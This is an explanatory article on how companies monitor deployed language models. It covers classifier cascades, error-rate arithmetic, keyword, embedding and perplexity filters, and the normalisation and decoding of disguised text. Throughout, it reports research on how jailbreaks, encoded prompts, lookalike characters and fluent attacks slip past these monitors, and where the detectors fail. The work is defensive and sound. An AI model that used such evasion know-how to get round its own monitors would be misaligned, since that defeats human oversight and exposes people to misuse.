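# Monitoring deployed AI systems for jailbreaks, multilingual abuse and encoded text

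## What monitoring a deployed model involves, and how its errors are counted

A company that offers a language model to the public usually trains it to decline harmful requests and runs separate software to monitor its use. A monitor is any system that reads a deployed model's prompts and responses and scores them for misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons or computer intrusion. A monitor that blocks a prompt or response when the score passes a set level is a filter. Much of the work on monitoring concerns jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent.

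Monitoring is now ordinary practice among the companies that build the most capable models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey by the research organisation GovAI, lists five practices these developers currently use to guard against extreme misuse by people outside governments. They filter the training data, train the model further afterwards, test it before release, and, once it is in use, monitor it and control who gets access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring and intervention methods as "nearly ubiquitous" among frontier systems, though with varying rigour. Developers combine these measures so that the failure of one does limited damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth.

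Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, publish safety frameworks. According to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), those frameworks mentioned input and output monitoring but did not specify how the firms do it. Smaller companies that build products on someone else's model may also need their own classifiers and user monitoring, according to the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

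### One request, from prompt to account

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to trace a single request. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable. Suppose a pharmacology student asks Sol how a certain toxin acts on nerve cells.

A fast topical classifier first checks only whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, the areas in which OpenAI rates these models as highly capable and therefore adds safeguards. It ignores a question about tax law but passes the student's question to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This second model determines which category of a threat taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if the category is high-risk. This arrangement is called a cascade: a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious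 cases to one that needs more.

Meanwhile Sol is producing its answer one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and the words appear on the student's screen as they come. As an extra check on Sol and Terra, small classifiers read the model's internal numerical states during generation, and the system pauses the stream if the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming. A separate check then examines the content, and the answer either resumes or stops there.

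The student sees a delay. According to OpenAI's help page, users get a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, then either the rest of the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. The student may also be able to retry with Luna, which is faster, less capable and exempt from this check. OpenAI tells users that a notice does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

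Other companies divide the work differently. An earlier Anthropic system, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) revisits, used one classifier on incoming prompts and another on the responses alone.

After a model has answered, OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for patterns across conversations that no single moment would reveal. This review depends on stored records. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, tighten its filters, invite the user to apply to a programme for vetted professionals, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A business whose app serves many people can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without affecting the app's other users.

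If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional live checks on everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may also temporarily limit API access to its models with the strongest cyber capabilities while it reviews suspicious activity.

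### Refusing, blocking and flagging

If the student gets no answer, the model may have refused because it was trained to decline such requests, or a classifier outside the model may have stopped an answer the model had begun. The two look similar on the screen, but they fail for different reasons. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from its models' refusals so that a prompt that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

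One of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of how much protection the outside layer adds. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%, and further fixes brought it to zero for that one attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, although it could see the safety reasoner's working and real attackers cannot.

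An outside detector can also flag a case without blocking it. A flag puts the case in a queue for review, so a mistaken flag mainly wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a mistaken block immediately interrupts somebody's legitimate work. But flagging delays the response, and some harm can happen in the meantime. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall once it has left.

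One study examined the timing of flags in monitoring AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For each harmful run, the researchers marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. They credited a monitor only if its first flag fell inside that window. On tasks where a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking pieces, monitors that judged the agent's actions met this standard in only 33–50% of harmful runs. Nearly all the failures were flags that came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

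The same experiments showed that counting a monitor's errors requires first deciding whether "harmful" describes the request or the outcome. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful runs and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most of the underlying models they tried as monitors still flagged 28–48% of these copies. The researchers count such flags as false positives, since no harm follows. That seems right for a filter, which has nothing left to block, but it is less clear for a team that reviews accounts, because someone who has tried five times to get help with an attack is worth knowing about even if the model refused every time.

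### Text the model can read and its detector cannot

Monitors have particular trouble with jailbreaks, with languages they read badly, and with text whose form someone has changed.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including fictional framing, claims of special authority, persuasion, and conversations that gradually turn harmful. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading the severity of each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and its ease of use, much as security teams already grade software flaws (reported by Ferreira, 2026, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

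Giarrusso and colleagues based their taxonomy partly on a contest in which 48 master's students attacked a small Italian-English model. The attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations. The researchers excluded attacks on the system's own instructions, leaving 91 successes, then gave GPT-5 the user's side of each and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 identified 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Because all 91 were real attacks, a detector that labelled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the test does not measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag a user who was not attempting one.

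Multilingual abuse is hardest to monitor in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models and detectors. Obfuscation is changing the form of text so that a detector does not recognise its content. It ranges from deliberate misspelling and lookalike characters to full encodings, which replace the original letters with other symbols.

These difficulties all arise because the model can understand text that its detector cannot. A large model learns from a vast range of writing, and picks up minor languages, odd spellings and common encodings without anyone setting out to teach them. Safety training and detectors draw on a much narrower set of examples, so the model may understand a request unlike those examples while its safeguards fail to recognise it. Giarrusso and colleagues borrow the term "mismatched generalisation" for the form of this problem that occurs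 within the model, when its abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training doesn't cover.

The explanation fits languages and encodings best. In many jailbreaks, a detector looking at one message can read every word and still miss a request that the model picks up, because the harmful meaning emerges only from the whole conversation or from what a story stands for.

It also implies that obfuscation works only when the model can undo it. In the students' contest, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven attack families, 9.4%. The target model had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it may have failed to follow much of the disguised text. If so, the low rate is weak evidence that larger models would resist these attacks.

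The obvious remedy is a detector as capable as the model it monitors, but running one on every message could cost about as much as running the model itself. Companies therefore rely on cascades, in which a first stage selects the messages that a more capable detector checks. A first stage that cannot interpret the text is a serious weakness, because the messages it misses never reach the more capable detector.

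### Threshold and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and the company flags cases that score above a threshold it chooses. In Pramod and colleagues' experiments, the score is a suspicion rating from 1 to 10. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse. Because moving the threshold changes the catch rate without changing the detector, a catch rate means little without the number of false flags at the same threshold.

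Four quantities describe the result:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.
- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Recall, or the catch rate, is one minus the miss rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful.
- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

The first two have different denominators, harmless cases for one and harmful cases for the other, so neither depends directly on how common misuse is. Precision does. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

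precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That is 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations, or 900, and misses the other 100.

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
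|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 900 | about 900 | 50% |

More than 99 of every 100 flags here are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of harmless conversations. Perfect recall with the same 1% false-positive rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, because the ten million harmless conversations would still produce just as many false flags. For even half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

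Precision depends as much on how common misuse is in the traffic as on the detector. If misuse were ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, the detector in the 0.05% row would have a precision of 64% instead of 15%.

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough comparison with the rate of 1 in 10,000. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy, or roughly 1 in 11,600. For disallowed sexual content, the figure was 0.07%, about 1 in 1,400. These figures measure bad answers rather than bad requests, and they cover ordinary policy categories, so the rate of serious attempts at, say, biological misuse could be very different. OpenAI adds that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The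 grader is also a detector, and when violations are this rare, a small false-positive rate can distort the estimate.

### Figures that mislead

A monitor's published recall is hard to judge on its own. On a test set of difficult cases, OpenAI's two-stage system flagged 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cyber cases, missing about 5% and 19%. OpenAI reports no false-positive rate with these figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision. The test set also mixes borderline real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples, so recall on it may not match recall on what attackers actually send.

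Companies sometimes publish a production refusal rate instead, which is the share of real traffic that a filter blocks, rightly or wrongly. This differs from the false-positive rate because it also counts harmful conversations that the filter correctly blocks. In the 0.05% row of the table the two rates are close, since the filter would block 5,900 of 10 million conversations, or 0.059%. The relative difference grows as the false-positive rate falls. At a false-positive rate of 0.005%, the same filter would block about 500 harmless conversations and 900 harmful ones, a production refusal rate of 0.014%, nearly three times its false-positive rate.

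The production figure also depends on the traffic, so a wave of attacks raises it even if the filter treats ordinary users exactly as before. A raw count does not separate wrong blocks from right ones, so someone has to examine the blocked cases and decide which were harmless. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and concedes that they can create friction for benign users. OpenAI's figure does not show how much of the increase comes from blocking harmless activity.

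Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is misleading when misuse is rare. In the worked example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Researchers often prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate, and many test sets are about half harmful. On a test set like that, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 94.2% and the one with a 0.05% rate has an F1 of 94.7%, so they look almost equally good. On the invented traffic, their F1 scores are about 2% and 26%, and the first flags twenty times as many harmless conversations as the second.

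Pramod and colleagues drop F1 for this reason. They cap the false-positive rate and report how much misuse a monitor catches within that limit. They also report AUC, a common summary score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company could use in practice. One of their monitors received only an agent's latest message, and another scored the agent's action using the earlier conversation as well. On split-up harmful tasks, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.904 and 0.911. With the false-positive rate capped, the first caught 78% of the harmful runs and the second caught 94%.

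Those experiments allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%. That may be reasonable for comparing monitors on a few thousand test cases, but a filter with that rate would block about a million harmless conversations a day on the hypothetical service.

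## Word lists, known-prompt matching and perplexity filters

The detectors that need the least compute check whether a text contains certain words, resembles a known prompt, or has wording that is unusually hard to predict. A company can run them on every message, but most of their mistakes happen because they check these features and not what the user wants.

### Keyword and pattern rules

A keyword rule checks whether a prompt or response contains any phrase from a list. A regular expression is a pattern that matches many strings, such as any digits laid out like a phone number, so one rule can cover many variants. Neither needs a language model, and a reviewer can see which phrase triggered the flag. *SoK* (2025), a survey and test of jailbreak defences, lists speed and transparency as the strengths of such rules. Their weakness is that a new jailbreak may match none of the stored patterns.

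Rules work best on formulaic text. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a rule to score about 215,000 model responses. It counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, is not an error or a provider's block, and contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases. The rule recognises standard refusals well because models refuse in much the same words each time. It misclassifies replies that include a refusal phrase but then comply, and refusals in unusual words.

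Harmful requests have no such stock phrasing. Their vocabulary also appears in news reports, homework and crime fiction, so a list long enough to catch much misuse also flags a lot of harmless text. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which introduces a multilingual detector, used a static keyword filter as a baseline. The filter had a recall of 81.8%, a precision of 69.1% and an accuracy of 75.0%. These figures imply that a little under half of the test prompts were harmful and that the filter flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 3 million false flags daily, and fewer than 1 flag in 3,000 would be correct. The filter was included for comparison with the paper's own system, which had near-perfect reported scores, so there was little reason to tune it. A carefully written list would probably do better, though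 each language would need its own.

### Matching against known jailbreaks

A company can also store whole jailbreak prompts and compare new messages with them. In exact matching, software computes a short fingerprint of each message and checks whether it is on file. This hardly ever flags an innocent user, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so an edited prompt no longer matches. Fuzzy matching tolerates small edits by counting the word sequences that two texts share, or the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. It suits long jailbreak templates, in which a user may replace only the question at the end. However, it also flags people who quote a template to discuss it, and it fails when someone rewrites or translates the whole text.

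Embedding similarity is meant to catch reworded versions of known prompts. An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored 13,811 English jailbreak prompts as lists of 1,024 numbers. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between a new prompt's list and every stored list. This value is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The detector flags the prompt if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. The comparison takes about 14 million multiplications plus one pass through the embedding model, which is far less computation than generating a chatbot's reply.

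With the false-positive rate held to about 1%, the results on English prompts varied enormously:

| Test set | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Prompts that mostly follow standard attack templates | 91.9% |
| Other prompts from the dataset that supplied the stored ones | 25.6% |
| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, the most varied set | 3.3% |

The detector caught only 25.6% of those attacks even though they come from the same source as the stored prompts. The harmless prompts in that test also come from that source, and many of them evidently resemble the attacks, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them misses most of the attacks. At a much looser threshold, the detector caught 98.1% of the attacks but also flagged 80.1% of the harmless prompts.

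Storing more prompts does not solve this. The detector uses only the highest similarity, so an extra stored prompt can raise a message's score but never lower it. With only a quarter of the prompts stored, the looser setting caught 94.8% of attacks and flagged 63.2% of harmless prompts. Using the full store raised the first figure by about 3 percentage points and the second by 17.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on this dataset by 96.2% on average. They cannot have used the strict threshold for this figure, because their counts imply that only 8 of 500 harmful prompts got through in one of the runs.

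### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter needs no list. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The filter looks up the probabilities of the tokens that did come next and combines them into one number. For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ),

which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

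Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms average about −1.5, so the perplexity is about 4.5. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be about 30. A perplexity of 1,000 means the tokens were, on average, as unlikely as any one of 1,000 equally likely options.

In a short text, one odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, a small, early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and a typo that adds a second "d" to the end raises it to 1,045.

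Long texts have the opposite problem. If 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 35. A windowed filter therefore cuts the text into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. In this example the last 20 tokens would stand out at once. But a long harmless text also contains many stretches, and one unusual name or formula may be enough to flag it. (A simpler relative, which *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes for spotting encoded text, counts the characters per token.)

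### Filters built for gibberish

Perplexity filters for jailbreaks date from 2023 and were a response to one kind of attack, in which a search program added 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusted them over 500 steps to stop the model from refusing. The added text was usually gibberish.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed perplexity filters against this attack. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters let all of those requests through and flagged only the gibberish. Across five small models, the plain filter caught at least 99% of the machine-optimised prompts, and the windowed filter, using ten-token stretches, caught essentially all of them.

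The researchers then rewarded the search program for low perplexity as well as for success, but it had difficulty achieving both. When they weighted low perplexity as heavily as they could without making the attack ineffective, only 20% of the attacks passed the windowed filter, although shortening the added string to ten tokens raised that to 32%. This was encouraging because attackers in image recognition had usually found ways around such detectors.

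The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a collection of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed one 8.9%. Even at the lower rate, the hypothetical service would stop more than 600,000 harmless conversations a day. Jain and colleagues called losing one prompt in ten untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

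A narrower rule can produce far fewer false positives. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes one that examines only the beginning and end of prompts longer than 20 words. It caught 49 of 50 machine-optimised attacks, but this means little because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks. The more useful result is that it flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts, which would amount to about 4,000 false flags a day on the hypothetical service. NVIDIA warns that the rule is meant for English and gives significantly more false positives on other languages and on code.

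The toolkit's other perplexity rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results, so it picks out long, predictable prompts rather than gibberish. It caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts, many of which resembled the standing instructions developers write for a chatbot.

Both rules use a separate copy of GPT-2 Large. When NVIDIA tested the type of set-up it recommends, the check took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. If the detector goes down, the toolkit logs the failure and lets requests through.

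### Fluent attacks

Most jailbreaks contain no gibberish for a perplexity filter to detect. *SoK* tested one such filter against nine types of attack on Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta. The filter flagged 38% of the machine-optimised strings and nothing from the other eight types, which included jailbreaks collected from the internet, harmful requests in Bengali and attacks spread over several messages. It also had the lowest false-positive rate of the detectors compared, but a filter that flags almost nothing will produce few false positives.

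The 38% detection rate is far below the near-perfect detection of 2023, even though both tests used the same method to set the threshold. The different collections of harmful requests used to set it may explain much of the gap, because a single oddly worded request in a collection can raise the threshold.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), covers attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. A perplexity filter makes the same calculation for these attacks as for jailbreaks, although here the user is the victim rather than the attacker. When a program generated the attacks as unreadable strings, a filter with 20-token windows caught 90.5% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 81% with no false positives on the test emails.

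The filter did poorly against two other attack programs, which wrote in ordinary sentences. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe even a 1% false-positive rate as high. They also warn that harmless code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. They expect the filter to add almost no computation if engineers build it into the model's normal operation, which already produces the necessary probabilities.

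### The August 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences that work on the input, including a perplexity filter. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and ran them on six openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the perplexity filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

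The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A prompt's perplexity is the same whichever chatbot will answer it, provided the same model does the scoring, and a prompt that stays under the lowest threshold also stays under the other four. The result is therefore zero detections among 100 prompts. The researchers had also defined the attacks they were studying as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, so the filter had little chance of detecting them. They argue that no threshold could work without discarding most harmless traffic. That may be true of these prompts, but they ran no harmless prompts through the filter to check.

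A separate "token-ratio" rule filtered 803 records, or 27%. The paper never defines this rule, and its list of settings confusingly describes the perplexity filter as a token-ratio detector, with a ten-token window and thresholds from 2 to 10. These can hardly be ordinary perplexity thresholds, since much normal prose would exceed them, but they may be multiples of some baseline. Without a definition or a false-positive rate, readers can't judge whether catching 27% of the attacks is a good result.

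Some of the smaller differences also look like noise. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 100 prompts without a defence but had a 5% attack success rate with the perplexity filter, even though a filter that only scores prompts should not make a model more compliant.

Like the perplexity filter, the other five defences did little to stop the attacks. Four of them alter the prompt, for instance by swapping characters, deleting the end or paraphrasing, and then check or compare the results. On average, 13.3% of attacks succeeded without any defence, while the averages for these four ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures to a shared assumption that the harmful part of a prompt is a fragile string. If a jailbreak works through its meaning, paraphrasing it leaves the attack intact. The sixth defence added up suspicion over a whole conversation, and it missed 2,220 of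 2,526 successful jailbreaks.

### What the cheap detectors are good for

Much abuse may still be repetitive enough for these methods to catch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates novice users by assuming they copy jailbreaks from a public website, choosing popular ones most often. The assumption is reasonable, and a store of known prompts should work well against such users.

Rules are also quick to produce. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 variants per strategy, and then had a model write regular expressions to catch them. New attacks using the same strategies succeeded less than a fifteenth as often as before. Against altered versions of the strategies, the regular expressions lost much of their advantage, as did a classifier built on embeddings. A guard model, which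 is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, remained more effective. All the methods somewhat increased refusals of harmless prompts. Regular expressions are therefore a sensible stopgap while a company retrains something better.

Perplexity rules have the narrower purpose of making machine-optimised strings harder to use. NVIDIA's check on the beginning and end of a prompt comes closest to doing this at a tolerable false-positive rate, at least for English prose.

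In a cascade, a match from any of these detectors is a good reason to send the message to a more capable detector. But a new jailbreak in fluent prose will usually match nothing, so it is risky to skip that step just because nothing matched.

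## Detecting encoded, disguised and compressed text

Encoding a request defeats word lists and stored prompts because none of the original wording remains for them to match. Base64, one of the most common encodings, rewrites data using 64 letters, digits and symbols, turning "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". Capable chatbots can read it, but many detectors cannot. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two openly available guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and neither blocked any of the harmful prompts in Base64, hexadecimal or binary.

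A monitor can try to detect that a text is encoded, or it can try to recover what the text says. Detection usually takes less work, but it doesn't show whether the text is harmful, so a monitor has to recover the content to judge it. A Base64 string may contain a company's logo or a request for help with a weapon. Maddula (2026) points out in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* that people routinely paste source code, error logs and Base64 strings into AI systems.

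### Converting text to a standard form

Recovery starts with normalisation, which converts disguised text to a standard form before a detector checks it. Much of this work concerns Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Two characters can look identical on screen but have different numbers, so a word with one letter swapped for a lookalike no longer matches a word list. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, may also break the word into unfamiliar pieces.

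*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a clean-up in five steps. The paper is about detecting AI-written text, but a misuse monitor can use the same sequence:

1. Replace look-alike letters. A table maps Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and decorative characters to the Latin letters they resemble.
2. Simplify the typography, so that curly quotation marks, long dashes and fraction symbols become their plain keyboard equivalents.
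3. Split each character into its base letter and any accents, discard the accents, and recombine what is left.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters, including those with no width and those that control the direction of text.
5. Reduce each run of spaces to one.

The first step needs its own table because the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are unrelated letters in Unicode, so splitting characters into their parts, as in the third step, does not turn one into the other.

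The whole sequence takes very little computation, but it destroys information. Removing accents makes the Vietnamese words *ma*, *má* and *mà* identical, although they mean different things. The look-alike table would replace some letters in genuine Russian words with Latin ones. These steps suit English, and a company whose users write in other languages needs to choose the steps by language or also run its detector on the original text.

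*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that companies inspect both the original and the cleaned-up text, log whatever the clean-up removed, and raise an alert when the original contained control or formatting characters. Logging takes few resources, but an alert on every invisible character would flag many ordinary users. Persian spelling uses one to separate parts of a word, some emoji consist of several symbols joined by one, and text copied from websites often contains others. It makes more sense to delete invisible characters from the detector's copy and treat them as suspicious only when they appear in unusual numbers or places.

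A company that trains its own detector also has to decide when to normalise text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* first normalised both the training examples and the texts to be classified, but found that normalising the training examples removed the disguised text the detector could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and normalises only when the detector is in use.

### Decoding and checking again

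Unicode clean-up leaves Base64 unchanged because Base64 already consists of ordinary characters, so a monitor also needs decoders. It searches for stretches of text that fit a known encoding, decodes them and checks whether the result is readable. The readability check is necessary because many ordinary strings are also valid Base64. The word "software", for example, decodes to six meaningless bytes. The monitor passes any readable result to the detector along with the original message.

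Decoding a text once may not be enough, since the result can contain another encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, recommends applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the result at each level. The scanner it examines could already catch look-alike letters, invisible characters and the character codes used in web pages, but it missed instructions in Base64 and in the encoding used for web addresses. A company that adds repeated decoding also has to limit the number of passes and the size of the output, because a small compressed file can expand into an enormous one.

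Normalisation reverses only the transformations its designers included. If a user makes up a code during a conversation, or an attacker fine-tunes a model to understand a new cipher, the monitor has no decoder for it.

### How well layered filters have worked

In October 2026, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues tested a language model with and without a protective layer (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*). The model read security logs and suggested responses to possible intrusions. They planted harmful requests in 200 log entries and disguised 50 of them. They also used 1,000 harmless log lines.

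The protective layer was a proxy, a program that sits between the user's software and the model. Built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, it asks a language model to check each message before the main model sees it and to check the answer afterwards. The researchers also wrote a pre-filter that used fixed rules and Unicode normalisation, with no language model. The numbers caught were as follows:

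| Disguise | Prompts | Model alone | Proxy | Rule-based pre-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 20 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Base64 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Text posing as a system message | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Invisible characters | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The samples are so small that a detector that catches only 55% of prompts with invisible characters would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. The pre-filter's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Koutidis and colleagues designed it to reverse exactly the four changes they had made. It could not help with the 150 undisguised attacks.

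The proxy's score on Base64 may not show that it could read Base64, because its checking model was instructed to treat encoded content as a warning sign and only needed to notice the encoding. This works well for security logs in which harmless entries rarely contain encoded text, but messages to a chatbot for programmers would contain far more of it. The proxy wrongly flagged one of the 1,000 harmless lines and the pre-filter flagged none, but those lines came from standard system logs, so neither figure shows how often harmless chat messages would be flagged.

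The proxy also raised the median time per request from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because a message that passes the checks needs three model calls in sequence. The researchers ran everything on one desktop-class machine. Data-centre hardware would be faster, but the extra calls would remain. Putting the pre-filter in front barely reduced the delay, because most requests are harmless and still need all three calls. When a small language model decided which requests to send to the proxy, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall across all 200 attacks fell from 94.5% to 58.0%, a usual problem when the first stage of a cascade is poor.

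*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string. They used instructions to the model, a filter written in ordinary code and a second filter run by a language model. Other teams then tried to extract the secret. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that the chatbots remained useful, and attackers beat every one at least once.

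In the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used the competition's data in a controlled experiment, where the three layers together cut the attack success rate from about 90% to 15–25%. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Maloyan sorts the successful attacks into four classes. Three change the form of the text, which normalisation can undo. The fourth persuades the model that the request belongs to a legitimate task, so there is nothing to decode. The thesis does not measure how much of the improvement came from normalisation, and the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

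The filters in this competition also had an advantage over a misuse monitor because they could search for a known secret. One winning team worked out how the string would look in Base64, Base32 and hexadecimal, and removed those versions too. A company looking for requests for help with weapons has no single string to search for, so it has to decode whatever it finds and then judge the meaning.

### Counting characters per token

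A detector can use the model's own tokeniser if it only has to flag text as encoded. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes during training and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Enciphered text contains few of these common sequences, so the tokeniser splits it into short pieces.

*Broken-Token* illustrates the characters-per-token filter with a 613-character passage from a speech by Martin Luther King. GPT-4o's tokeniser divides the English version into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A simple cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet leaves the passage the same length but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the English version and flags the enciphered one.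 The check adds almost no computation because the model has to tokenise every message anyway.

The researchers collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary, the letter-shifting cipher, reversed text, and a style that replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They tried four tokenisers and chose the best threshold for each. Accuracy on the whole set was between 99.7% and 99.9%. Perplexity alone separated plain from encoded prompts much less cleanly.

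These accuracies are less informative than they seem, because five-sixths of the texts were encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would have been right 83% of the time. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.8%, which means about 238 of roughly 119,000 texts were misclassified. If all of these were plain prompts, the false-positive rate would be about 1.2% (238 of 19,816 plain prompts).

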